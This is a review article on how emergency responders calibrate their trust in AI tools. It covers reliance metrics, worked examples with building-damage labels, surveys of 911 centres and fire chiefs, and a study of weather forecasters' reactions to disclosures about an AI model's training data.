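# Trust calibration among emergency responders using AI: when transparency helps and when it does not

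## What does well-calibrated trust in an AI tool mean for emergency responders?

Trust calibration means matching a person's trust in a tool to how well the tool performs. Researchers developed the idea by studying autopilots, ship navigation and factory controls, where crews sometimes had accidents because they relied on a faulty machine and sometimes refused to use one that worked. Firefighters, paramedics, dispatchers and emergency managers can now make both mistakes with artificial intelligence.

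A small example comes from Alabama in October 2026, the month Hurricane Isaias came ashore on the Gulf Coast as a Category 3 storm. A county emergency manager (the official who plans for disasters, coordinates the response and often issues public warnings) used a chatbot to make a graphic of where a "sting jet" of high winds might threaten the coast, and published it. The meteorology was wrong, but a finished-looking map gives readers few clues about whether the winds on it are real. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026), an article for the news site Grist, gives a second-hand account from Laura Myers, director of the University of Alabama's Center for Advanced Public Safety, who heard the story from a meteorologist. By that account, the manager wanted people to focus on the risk in their own county, and the chatbot "did what he wanted it to do".

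Emergency responders include firefighters, paramedics, police officers, emergency managers, and the dispatchers who answer emergency calls, judge their urgency and send help. The AI tools they encounter include image-recognition models that turn satellite and aerial photographs into damage maps, and models that forecast floods, fires and storms. Software in call centres transcribes calls and suggests how urgent they are. Drones and robots search places that crews cannot safely enter, and language models draft warnings. According to Bittle, hundreds of companies market AI tools to emergency managers, and public communication is among the uses that interest agencies and startups most.

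*Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI*, by Snair, Miller and Erwin, gives a made-up alert about an ammonia leak that tells everyone in the "ERZ" to begin "SIP protocols". Few residents would understand this as an order to stay indoors. A chatbot can rewrite it in plain English in seconds. Bittle reports that most emergency management agencies do not let staff use generative AI, though Myers and most other experts in the field think that many do so anyway.

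### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Much of the later research starts from Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review in *Human Factors*. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that something will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of using the tool's output. In their model, beliefs about a tool shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the tool, and people act on that intention only if circumstances allow. For example, a dispatcher may trust a translation tool but have no time to open it, while a fire officer may follow a forecast of the fire's spread despite doubting it, because there is no other.

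A tool's trustworthiness is how well it actually does the task at hand, whatever anyone thinks of it. In *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, a survey of experiments on user trust, Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) point out that trustworthiness influences trust but does not fully determine it, since some people will doubt even the best model and people often trust a bad one.

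Lee and See sort the information that trust is based on into three kinds. Performance is what the tool does, including its past reliability. Process is how it works and whether that suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the present use is one they intended. The Isaias graphic looks poor on all three counts. A general chatbot has no published record of forecasting county-level winds, it does not run a model of the atmosphere unless someone connects it to one, and its makers did not build it to brief a coastal county on a hurricane. Someone who had seen the same chatbot write good press releases might still have thought well of it. Lee and See add that trust based on only one of the three kinds tends to be volatile.

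Overtrust is trust that exceeds a tool's capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. Overtrust leads to misuse. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

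Calibration in this sense concerns only the level of trust. Lee and See considered that insufficient, so they added resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust separates better performance from worse. With poor resolution, a large drop in a tool's capability produces only a small drop in trust. A person with high functional specificity trusts a tool for one job and not for another, such as a damage model on open suburban streets but not under tree cover. A person with high temporal specificity adjusts that trust as conditions change, such as when smoke drifts across the camera.

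Researchers often measure trust with a questionnaire, but the answers don't reliably predict what people do. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they would rely on an AI system tended to follow its advice, but the correlation was moderate (0.425). The stated attitude accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies of AI advice in risky or uncertain settings. In the only study that deliberately exposed people to the AI's errors, reliance fell less than trust ratings did. If an agency surveyed its staff after a tool had performed badly for a week, they could therefore report suitable scepticism but still follow the tool much as before.

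A study of transparency can show that people say they trust the tool more, that they follow it more, or that they make better decisions, but none of these results guarantees another.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means following an AI tool when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. No general rise or fall in trust can bring this about. Telling responders to be warier of AI would reduce overreliance, which is following the tool when it is wrong, but it would also lead them to reject correct advice, which is underreliance. Visser and colleagues argue that the ability to spot reasons not to rely on a tool in a given case is what protects people from overreliance. They suggest treating distrust as separate from low trust, so that a person can have high levels of both trust and distrust and work by the rule "trust but verify". They concede that researchers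 have hardly tested the idea.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) argue in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that counting how often people accept right advice and reject wrong advice is a poor measure of appropriate reliance, because people may agree with advice without relying on it. If a dispatcher has already decided that a caller is describing a cardiac arrest, and the software then suggests the same, the dispatcher's final decision doesn't show whether the software had any influence. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people judge each case alone, then show them the advice and let them revise their judgement. They count only the cases in which either the first judgement or the advice was right, but not both, which leaves four outcomes, depending on which was right and whether the person followed the advice.

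| First judgement | AI advice | Final decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |

Two ratios summarise them:

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = Σ CAIRᵢ / Σ CAᵢ

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = Σ CSRᵢ / Σ IAᵢ

The sums run over all cases *i*. CAᵢ equals 1 when the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, and CAIRᵢ equals 1 when the person also ended up right. IAᵢ equals 1 when the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, and CSRᵢ equals 1 when the person also kept the right answer. Each term is otherwise 0. RAIR is the share of initial mistakes that people correct when the advice is right, and RSR is the share of initially right answers that they keep when the advice is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues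 call the pair the appropriateness of reliance. Both range from 0 to 1, and a perfect user scores 1 on each.

Suppose an analyst labels 100 buildings as damaged or undamaged before seeing an AI tool's labels, and the two disagree on 30. The tool is right on 20 of these and the analyst on 10. The analyst switches to the tool's label in 15 of the 20 cases where the tool is right, and keeps the original label in 4 of the 10 where the tool is wrong. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is therefore 15/20, or 0.75, and relative self-reliance (RSR) is 4/10, or 0.40. This analyst accepts most of the tool's valid corrections but abandons correct judgments too often.

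Schemmer and colleagues tested the measure on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were fake with the help of a simple text classifier. The researchers chose reviews so that the classifier's advice was wrong half the time. Participants who got the advice without explanations had a RAIR of about 30% and an RSR of about 72%. They mostly kept their own answers, whether right or wrong, and their accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.9%. Judging hotel reviews is very different from emergency response, and the classifier is dated, so these figures do little more than illustrate the method.

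Measuring RAIR and RSR separately is useful when someone changes the tool's display. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised RAIR and lowered RSR compared with explanations that only pointed to features of the case. People became more likely to follow the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. A more recent experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), shows how a single score can be misleading. Adding written explanations raised its overall measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the gain came from people accepting more correct advice. When the advice was wrong, they overrode it about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%).

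A practical drawback of the method is that someone must record a judgement before the advice arrives. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) observe in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that many real decisions include no such step, and that people who commit to a first answer may stick to it. An emergency operations centre, for example, usually receives a damage map before anyone there has looked at the buildings. Researchers can still count the outputs that people accepted and those they reversed.

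### One hundred buildings

Suppose an AI tool labels 100 buildings as damaged or undamaged after a storm and gets 80 right. Two teams check the labels, and each team accepts 80 and reverses 20.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 72 | 64 |
| Wrong labels accepted | 8 | 16 |
| Right labels reversed | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong labels reversed | 12 | 4 |
| Buildings correct at the end | 84 | 68 |

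Comparing average trust with average accuracy would not distinguish the two teams. The tool is 80% accurate, and both teams accept 80% of its labels. If both teams also answered "about 80%" when a questionnaire asked how far they trusted it, a researcher making this comparison would call both perfectly calibrated. But Team A got four more buildings right than the tool alone, while Team B would have done better by accepting every label.

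Team B did no better than a team reversing labels by lot. Schoeffer and colleagues give the formula for people who cannot tell right advice from wrong. If they accept a share *a* of the output of a tool with accuracy *p*, their expected accuracy is

*a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *p*)

which here is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. For any tool that does better than a coin toss, reversing labels blindly can only lower the expected result. With the same 80 acceptances, the final score could have been anything from 60, if every reversal had hit a right label, to 100, if the teams had reversed all 20 wrong labels and no others. Their work also implies a limit on scepticism. With a tool that is right 80% of the time, a team that accepts fewer than 60 of the 100 labels must end up below 80, however shrewd its reversals, because there are only 20 errors to find.

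Team A might have noticed that the tool does badly on flat roofs, or that it mistakes blue tarpaulins for swimming pools. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish such systematic errors, which have a pattern people can learn, from random errors, which have none. If all the errors are random, the best a responder can do is always follow the tool if it is more accurate than they are, and never follow it if it is less accurate. Responders can tell when the tool is wrong only if its errors leave some sign, and information about the tool helps them on the spot only insofar as it helps them find that sign.

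Emergency responders can accept or reject a warning drafted by a language model, but they can also trim it, reword it or paste part of it into their own text. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) watched 34 people write customer-support answers with a language model that sometimes made things up. Some participants who had already written a correct answer added the AI's text after it, even where the two conflicted. A flood warning written this way could tell people both to leave and to stay put.

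### What people can learn about a tool

Transparency means giving users information about a tool's data, workings, performance or limits so that they can judge it. The evidence on responders and the public concerns five kinds:

- Training data: what the developers trained the tool on. A damage model might have learned from American houses after hurricanes and never have seen a masonry town after an earthquake.
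- Track record: how the tool has performed in the past, including where it fails. Forecasters call this verification.
- Confidence score: the probability that a tool attaches to its own output, for instance 95% for one building and 55% for the next.
- Explanation: information on why the tool gave a particular output, such as a highlighted patch of missing roof.
- AI label: a notice that AI wrote or produced a message.

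These could help in very different ways. An overall accuracy figure of 80% would not have separated Team A from Team B, since both already behaved as if they knew it. Accuracy figures broken down by roof type might have done so. Statements about training data leave users to work out whether the current disaster resembles the earlier ones. Confidence scores and explanations come with each output, so they could in principle identify the doubtful cases, provided the scores are well calibrated and someone has time to read the explanations. An AI label shows only where a message came from, so a reader who responds by doubting every labelled message a little more is no better at telling which ones are wrong.

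*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke on an expert system, a type of advice program common at the time. Information about the system brought users' confidence closer to its real reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

### Why emergencies are a hard case

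Emergency responders have little time. Rolling Stone's *Inside the Unregulated Patchwork* describes an official who feels pressure both to get emergency alerts right and to send them fast enough for people to act. She has seen others freeze at that moment. Checking an AI output takes minutes that a responder may not have, and reading a page of documentation on the tool takes longer.

The events are also rare, and people usually learn where a tool fails by using it often and finding out whether it was right. Fike and colleagues note that researchers built much of the theory of trust in automation on structured tasks, fairly stable feedback and single sources of information. A radiologist may read thousands of scans a year, but a county emergency manager may handle one major hurricane in a decade, and by then the vendor has replaced the software several times. During the storm, the manager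 has to weigh the AI output against radio traffic, callers' reports and official forecasts that may contradict it.

Responders learn late or never whether an AI tool was right. Surveyors may need weeks to establish which buildings were damaged, and by then the crews have gone home. Some decisions also remove the evidence needed to check them. If a town evacuates and nobody dies, responders can't tell from that outcome whether the fire or flood model was right about the danger.

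Mistakes in both directions do harm. On 29 July 2025, the chatbot Grok wrongly told users that tsunami alerts around the Pacific Rim were no longer in force, according to *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that* (Beaty, 2025). Anyone who believed it and stayed on the beach was dangerously overreliant on the chatbot. A dispatcher who dismisses a correct alert about a caller's failing heart also does harm, as does an official who orders a needless hospital evacuation. Accuracy figures don't show how serious each error is. Team A's 16 remaining errors could be worse than Team B's 32 if Team A's were collapsed houses marked as sound and Team B's were sound houses marked as collapsed.

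Several people also handle each output. A vendor's model marks a street, an analyst forwards the map, a manager issues the order and residents decide whether to obey. Each person knows less about the model than the one before. *Trusting Automation*, a later review of the field, criticises calibration research for neglecting cooperation and resilience in the system as a whole. That criticism applies here because a well-informed analyst is of limited use if the analyst's doubts are not passed on with the map.

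Researchers have seldom studied calibrated trust with emergency responders. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance by what people did rather than what they said. Twenty used lay people or online crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI instead of a real one. Experiments with crowd workers can show how a confidence score or an explanation affects someone new to a task. An experienced dispatcher might know enough to spot the tool's errors, but habits and pressures might keep the dispatcher from acting on that knowledge.

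## How much do responders use AI, and what do they say would earn their trust?

In the United States, 42% of 911 call centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI, according to a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. Carey reported the survey in *Survey* (2026), an article of 3 December for the news site EMS1. The respondents thought AI should start with routine work such as transcribing calls, handling non-emergency calls and translating. They broadly agreed that it will never replace public safety workers.

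SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI* (2026) appeared a day later and identifies the researchers as APCO International, an association of emergency communications staff, and RapidSOS, a company that sells AI software to 911 centres. The two articles almost certainly describe the same survey, since they list the same three tasks. If so, the larger figure probably includes centres that are "exploring" AI but have not begun to evaluate a product. Neither figure gives the share of centres already using AI on live calls, which is presumably well below 42%. It is also slightly unclear whether the figures count centres or people, because 740 people answered and several may work at the same big centre.

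An earlier survey of emergency communications centres also reported a figure of 42%, but this was the share of centres that did not yet use AI and were interested in doing so, according to Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response*. The numbers appear to come from the 2025 Pulse of 9-1-1 survey, which NENA's *Third Annual "Pulse of 9-1-1" Report Now Available* (2025) describes as a joint project of two professional associations, NENA and one other, and Carbyne, which sells call-handling software. Among centres that already had AI, a quarter used it to transcribe calls in real time and 19% to translate, while 10% were piloting automated triage or virtual assistants.

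When the same survey asked which capabilities would most relieve their workload, 49% of respondents chose automated triage, second only to translation at 55%. Triage, deciding how urgent a call is, is the most important judgement a dispatcher makes. It is not among the three priorities from December 2026, but the two surveys asked different questions, so this doesn't show that dispatchers have lost interest in it. One asked what would lighten the load and the other asked where AI should start, and an overworked dispatcher could sensibly answer "triage" to the first and "transcription" to the second. Built In also reports that 86% were at least somewhat comfortable with the idea of AI in call-taking, though most of them can't have worked with such a tool.

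### Fire chiefs and first responders

Fire chiefs mostly use AI for paperwork. CPSE, the Center for Public Safety Excellence, collected answers in July 2025 from chiefs and other key personnel, drawing on departments it accredits and officers who hold its credentials. FireRescue1's *Strategic Scan insights* (2026), an interview with the researchers Alex Henderson and Alex Fisher, gives results for 156 respondents. More than two-thirds used AI to proofread and revise documents. Far fewer used it for anything closer to a fire:

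| Use of AI | Respondents (of 156) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Writing after-action reports | 24 | 15% |
| Predictive analytics and fire risk assessment | 20 | 13% |
| Simulating fires for training | 16 | 10% |
| Detecting wildfires early | 13 | 8% |
| Incident command and strategy | 5 | 3% |
| Keeping track of crews on the fireground | 3 | 2% |

In the same survey, 59% said they were comfortable with AI and 18% uncomfortable. Henderson suspects that the two groups had different things in mind. The comfortable respondents may have been thinking of a particular tool they use routinely, and the uncomfortable ones may have used few such tools. He also points out that a free writing assistant takes little time to use and that its user can discard the result. A chief's comfort with that kind of software is therefore weak evidence that he would act on a prediction of where a roof will collapse.

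About 47% planned to adopt AI in operations, but most of those who described their plans meant work done before or between incidents, such as assessing risk, choosing station locations and analysing response data.

Respondents were less receptive to AI for training than Fisher expected. Seventy per cent had no plans to use it this way, and a surprising number called it ineffective or only slightly effective. Fisher, who has worked on AI simulations, says the software may draw a firefighter in a European-style helmet, or in dirty protective gear in a lesson about exposure to toxins. Any American firefighter would notice these mistakes at once, but a wrong fire-risk score for a city block has no such visible sign of error. Chiefs may therefore be most sceptical of AI where its errors are easiest to see, which isn't necessarily where it makes the most errors.

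Surveys by companies that sell to responders give higher figures. Mark43, a vendor of public safety software, surveyed American police, firefighters, emergency medical technicians and dispatchers online in October 2025 for its *2026 Public Safety Trends Report*. Security Today (2026) gives the results as 51% for using AI to automate administrative tasks, 49% for video surveillance and facial recognition, and 47% for training and simulation. The training figure is hard to reconcile with the fire chiefs' answers from three months earlier. Adoption cannot have risen that much in a single summer, so the difference must come largely from who answered and what they were asked.

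In Mark43's survey, 93% of law enforcement respondents trusted their peers and leaders to use AI responsibly. This figure measures trust in colleagues rather than in the AI itself, so an officer could fully trust a sergeant without knowing whether a facial-recognition match is correct.

Interviews might explain such numbers, but few researchers have interviewed responders about AI in any depth, and the tools change quickly. Vega (2024) interviewed fire service executives in Texas for a National Fire Academy paper, *Intelligent Response Enhancing Fire and Emergency Services*. The executives saw AI as a way to improve awareness of a developing incident and shorten reaction times, but they had reservations, including about data protection. Executives like these decide what a department buys, and the crews who would have to act on the output may see it differently.

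### Why emergency managers hold back

Emergency managers have given the fullest account of their worries. *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) describes workshops and interviews that Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, held between December 2025 and March 2026. The 49 participants came from 37 government, nonprofit, intergovernmental and academic organisations, so many of them were not practising emergency managers. Officials from 14 states, counties, cities and towns took part in the first series. The Markle Foundation launched the project to spread responsible use of AI in emergency management, so the group probably included few people who think AI has no place there.

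Even so, many participants doubted the accuracy of current models and feared that AI would erode the human knowledge, experience and empathy their work depends on. Many also doubted that the technology industry could contain the harm. Few worried much about losing their jobs, since most offices have hardly any staff to replace. Some feared they would fall behind the private sector and the public, and be unable to understand or challenge actions that others took based on AI.

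The responders most wanted AI to help with situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what is happening and what is about to happen. Predictive analytics for decisions ranked first among 40 proposed uses. Giving a tool this job is much more dangerous than having it proofread. If a model wrongly predicts that a river will stay within its banks, discarding the prediction after the town has flooded won't undo the damage.

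Misra, Katz and colleagues at Virginia Tech compared emergency managers with the general public in *Toward a person-environment fit framework for artificial intelligence implementation in the public sector* (2024). According to Greenberg and Anderson, the managers were less likely than the public to use AI to make decisions because of concern about implementation rather than a general fear of AI. The respondents were judging older tools, and the comparison may have changed since. But whether managers fear AI or worry about how it is implemented still matters to anyone who hopes that transparency will change what they do.

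In Lee and See's model of trust, people act on their trust only if circumstances allow. The Aspen participants described many circumstances that prevent this. Purchasing can take months or years, by which time the product has changed. Existing systems often cannot exchange data. Small jurisdictions may have nobody on staff who can advise on AI, and more than half of local emergency management agencies have one full-time employee or none. A manager in such an office might trust a flood model completely and still never use it. Explaining the model's forecasts would not help, because the manager already trusts them. Researchers therefore can't infer from low use that responders trust AI too little.

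### Use without permission

Greenberg and Anderson report that some emergency managers without an approved chatbot, or their staff, were using language models through personal accounts. Those users said they entered only public information, because they did not fully understand how the companies store their data. Participants whose organisations had not approved a model worried about how their teams were using them, and above all that less experienced staff would miss errors and base recommendations on them. This fits the informal use that Bittle describes.

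In the fire chiefs' survey, only 40% of respondents said the authority they work under provides access to AI tools, yet more than two-thirds used AI to proofread and revise documents. If both figures are shares of all 156 respondents, at least a quarter were using tools their authority had not supplied. Only 14% of departments had a formal policy on AI. PowerDMS's *New report finds public safety agencies are adopting AI* (2026), a press release on a survey of nearly 2,000 public safety professionals, describes a similar pattern of agencies adopting AI without consistent policies or training. PowerDMS sells software for managing policies and training, so it has a commercial interest in this finding, but the fire chiefs' figures are consistent with it.

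Unofficial use makes surveys less reliable, because staff may not admit to something their employer forbids. It also limits how much disclosure can help. A county might negotiate with a vendor for test results and a list of known failures, and train its staff to read them, but that information doesn't cover the free chatbot an emergency manager uses on a phone to draft an evacuation message.

### What responders say they want

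Accuracy comes up most often. When Aspen Digital asked experts what matters when deciding whether to adopt an AI tool, they named performance more than any other criterion. On performance, Greenberg and Anderson ask whether the tool has worked in the real world or only in simulations, and whether the vendor is open about its shortcomings. Fisher says that if fire chiefs are going to place stations and crews based on AI analysis, someone on the team needs the expertise to check it. Henderson thinks firefighters are less resistant to change than their reputation suggests and will adopt a tool once someone proves that it works.

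The 14 criteria on the Aspen list do not include an explanation of how the tool reaches its answers. Cost comes second, and user support third. Clinicians put more weight on understanding. In a survey of acute-care clinicians, whose work overlaps with that of paramedics, 79% said that understanding how AI produces its outputs increases their trust, while 47% thought AI reliable and accurate. The groups may differ partly because the Aspen experts were imagining a purchase, where buyers naturally ask about past performance, while a clinician who gets a surprising recommendation for a patient wants to know where it came from.

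Responders also want to keep the final decision. Nearly all the 911 professionals agreed that AI will never replace them. That is partly a prediction about jobs, but it fits the principle Greenberg and Anderson drew from the workshops that AI should add to human judgement and public officials should stay accountable for their decisions. One jurisdiction already applies a "trust but verify" rule when it uses a language model to assess plans against set criteria. An experienced planner checks the output, and has time to do so because the review happens in an office.

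The fire service also worries about accountability. Fisher expects that someone will eventually make a decision based on inaccurate information from AI, and asks who will be held responsible. Only 14% of departments have formal policies, so most chiefs probably could not answer that question.

### Would getting what they want improve their decisions?

These answers are useful to anyone designing or buying a tool, since people will hardly use one that ignores their main concerns. It is much harder to conclude from clinicians saying that understanding increases their trust that explanations will help them decide. They are reporting on their own attitudes, which people are not especially good at. Even if they are all right about themselves, understanding would increase their trust, which is an improvement only when the tool deserves it.

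Suppose an explanation leads people to accept 80% of a tool's outputs instead of 70%, but doesn't help them see which outputs are wrong. If the tool is right 80% of the time, the formula from Schoeffer and colleagues shows the expected accuracy of the final decisions rising from 62% to 68%. If the same tool is used in a disaster unlike any in its training data and is right only 40% of the time, expected accuracy falls from 46% to 44%. A questionnaire could show the same rise in trust in both cases, even though the explanation improved decisions in only the first.

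If the same clinicians answered both questions, at least 32% said that understanding increases their trust but did not rate AI as reliable and accurate. Some of them may believe that AI is better than it looks, so an explanation would reassure them. Others may think that it is unreliable but that an explanation would show them which outputs to reject. Only the second group is describing appropriate reliance, and the percentages don't show how many clinicians are in each. The reliability question is also weak because it covers AI in general. A transcription tool and a sepsis alarm have different error rates, so no single level of trust in "AI" could be right for both.

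Similarly, the authority to overrule the AI helps only if responders can recognise its errors. In the example of the hundred buildings, Team B had that authority and used it to reverse 16 correct labels. Responders are surely right to insist on it, because without it they could not correct even the errors they saw.

Clear accountability could lead dispatchers to follow doubtful alerts if they expect blame for ignoring one, or to ignore good alerts if they expect blame for acting on a false one. Staff's stated wish for clear rules doesn't show which rules would lead them to judge each alert on its merits.

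The samples add to the uncertainty. Accredited departments and credentialed chiefs are probably better organised than average, and responders with strong views on AI are more likely to finish a questionnaire about it. Even a random sample of 156 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either side of the 59% who felt comfortable, and this sample was not random. Several sponsors also sell the products covered by the questions. The answers still have some value, but the exact percentages deserve less attention than the points on which different groups agree, such as the wish for accurate tools and the preference for starting with routine work.

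A survey could come closer to measuring calibration if it asked about one tool and one kind of mistake. For instance, a 911 centre could ask its dispatchers how often the transcription software gets a street address wrong, and on which calls, then compare their estimates with the recordings. Dispatchers who correctly said "about one in fifty, mostly on bad mobile lines" would know to check addresses more carefully on those lines. Their comfort with AI, which most of these surveys recorded, would add little to that knowledge.

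## Does telling people about the training data change their trust?

Models tend to do worse on cases unlike their training examples, so describing those examples gives users a chance to guess where a tool will fail. The examples might be emergency calls paired with correct transcripts, or aerial photographs with the damaged buildings marked. Dispatchers who use transcription software every day may notice that it garbles addresses on bad mobile lines. New users could predict this if they knew that the developers had trained it mostly on clear recordings.

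A thorough description of the training data covers the places, hazards, seasons and people in it. A camera system trained to spot wildfire smoke in dry summers may raise false alarms in autumn fog, and speech software trained on few examples of a regional accent may mishear callers who have it. The description should also cover the labels, which are the answers people assigned to the examples, and say who assigned them and how accurately. If the labellers saw buildings only from above, they will have missed damage that isn't visible from there, and a model trained to reproduce their labels will miss it too.

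### Using a model outside the region it learned from

Suppose a state buys a damage model trained on American houses after hurricanes. Wind damage to a house usually shows on the roof, so the model does well by detecting missing shingles and exposed timber. The state then uses it after an earthquake, in a city with many concrete apartment blocks. When the ground floor of a block collapses, the roof can come down almost in one piece, so the building looks intact from above and the model labels it undamaged.

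Suppose the model labels 100 buildings in this city. It gets 65 of the 70 houses right but only 15 of the 30 apartment blocks, so it is 80% accurate overall. A team has time to inspect 30 buildings on the ground, and its inspections are always right. If the team picks buildings at random, it can expect to find 6 of the 20 errors, raising the number of correct labels to 86. If it inspects the 30 apartment blocks, it finds 15 errors, raising the number to 95.

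The training-data statement would not by itself get the team from 86 to 95. Someone also has to notice that the city's buildings differ from those in the data, and work out that they look different from above when they collapse. A structural engineer might see this at once, while a duty officer who reads "trained on post-hurricane imagery" might not. A vendor's statement may also be too vague to help either.

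### What weather forecasters made of it

Weather forecasters advise responders but are not responders. They are used to judging models, and they have more time and training for it than most emergency managers. *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (Cains, Wirz and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 16 forecasters at the US National Weather Service, conducted between October 2021 and May 2022. Half had worked there for 16 years or more.

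Each forecaster examined one of two prototypes. Nine saw a neural network that estimates whether a predicted storm will be a supercell, part of a line of storms, or disorganised. The other seven saw a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) that predicts the chance of hail at least 2.54 centimetres across. After reading one slide of background, the forecasters rated the product's trustworthiness from 0 to 10. They then read six notes about it, thinking aloud, and sorted the notes by whether each made the product seem less trustworthy, more trustworthy or neither. Finally, they rated the product again.

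| Subject of the note | Raised | No change | Lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI technique | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Training | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Track record | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| Developers | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Interactive display (storm type only) | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Use with a second weather model (storm type only) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Input variables (hail only) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Comparison with an official hail forecast (hail only) | 4 | 3 | 0 |

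Cains and colleagues report only 14 answers for training, so the table contains 94 judgements instead of 96. Of these, 71 were favourable and 3 were unfavourable. The forecasters' first ratings ranged from 2 to 8, though three declined to give one because they knew too little. The final ratings ranged from 3.5 to 9, and most were 7 or higher.

Some forecasters thought better of a product after reading about its training because they recognised the sources of the data. Some who saw the hail model liked that its training period matched the hail season, and several forecasters liked that people had labelled the storm images by hand. Others saw hand-labelling as a source of uncertainty because experts disagree about storm types, and one expected "differences in opinion and some lack of consistency". According to slides by AI2ES, the research institute behind the study, hand-labelling helped only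 if the people doing it had relevant expertise.

It is unclear how much of the increase the two prototypes deserved. Every forecaster read about a serious product from a reputable team, so the study can't show whether a description of poor training data would have lowered the ratings as readily as these descriptions raised them. Some forecasters seem to have responded to getting any information at all. Politeness may also have raised the ratings, since members of the research team built the prototypes, although the developers did not take part in the interviews.

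All three unfavourable judgements concerned data. One forecaster wanted a larger dataset covering a longer period for the storm-type model, to account for seasonal or climatic patterns. The other two objected to its use with a second weather model.

### Trained on one weather model, used with another

The storm-type network classifies storms simulated by a numerical weather model, which uses the laws of physics to simulate the atmosphere. The developers trained it on output from one such model, the Weather Research and Forecasting model (WRF), and then applied it to output from another, the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR). After learning this, two forecasters trusted the product less, three did not change their minds and four trusted it more.

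The two who lost trust may well have been right. Different simulations of the same afternoon can produce storms of different sizes, shapes and strengths. A network that has learned what a supercell looks like in WRF may also have learned quirks of WRF that would cause errors on HRRR output. This is the same problem as with the hurricane model and the apartment blocks, though probably much milder. Good results on WRF storms don't establish that the network works on HRRR storms, so someone has to test it on those separately.

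The four who gained trust did so because they knew the HRRR from their own work and found the predicted storms in sensible places. Some also thought the network had done well despite the differences between the simulations. This evidence is real but weak, because it comes from examples that the developers supplied. Some of those who reported no change pointed to the same mismatch as the two who lost trust. Experts in the same profession can therefore respond differently to a disclosure, even when it is accurate and clear.

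Ideally, a forecaster would trust the network with WRF output and withhold judgement on HRRR output until someone had verified it. Lee and See would call this high functional specificity. A single rating from 0 to 10 can't distinguish this forecaster from a colleague who has become warier of the whole product.

The word "AI" seems to have mattered much less than these details. Some forecasters saw slides that called the product AI, and others saw the same technical content described as "new guidance". Cains and colleagues found no meaningful difference in how the two groups assessed the product, but with 16 people they could have detected only a very large one. The "new guidance" slides also named the technique, and two forecasters later said that the name had made them think of AI. Attitudes to the label may also have changed since 2022.

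### When to tell them

Before the interviews, the forecasters rated 20 kinds of information as essential, useful or unnecessary, once for learning a new tool and once for using it on shift. All 16 rated knowing the training data as essential or useful for learning the tool, but fewer than half rated it as essential for use on shift. At least half rated the tool's failure modes, its track record and a way to compare its output with observations as essential on shift.

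The interviews explain the difference. One forecaster wanted to know how the model derived its probabilities, but in "preseason training", not on the day of a severe storm. Another was happy to learn as much as possible, "but obviously not in a warning scenario". Several said they had more information than they could look at, so they used whatever helped them most.

An agency can teach responders about the training data in advance, so nobody needs to read about it while a fire is approaching. But an emergency manager then has to remember a gap in the data months later and recognise that the current disaster falls into it. Agencies can prepare for hurricanes before each season, but a county that trains its staff on a damage model may not have an earthquake for twenty years.

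Most of the forecasters also saw written information as only a start. One had little faith in reports that a model had worked well "for wherever the study was done" and wanted to try it personally several times first. Another said that using a product once or twice would not make it more trustworthy. No final rating reached 10. Forecasters can get this repeated experience because they see weather every day, whereas emergency managers may have little besides the written account.

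### Good labels and a biased system

In *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, Chen and Sundar (2023) tested whether people still trust a system with good training data after seeing it fail. In July 2022, they recruited 430 people online and showed them an "Emotion Reader AI" supposedly trained on nearly 10,000 photographs of faces. The AI was fake, so the researchers could control everything the participants saw.

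The 2 × 4 × 3 design had 24 combinations. Participants first saw one of four versions of where the labels came from: they watched a crowd worker label faces, saw a labelling feature they could not use, could choose to label some faces themselves, or had to label some. They then saw a sample of labelled faces in which either all the labels were right or half were wrong. Finally, they either saw no results or saw the system classify two white and two Black faces, with all four right or both Black faces wrong.

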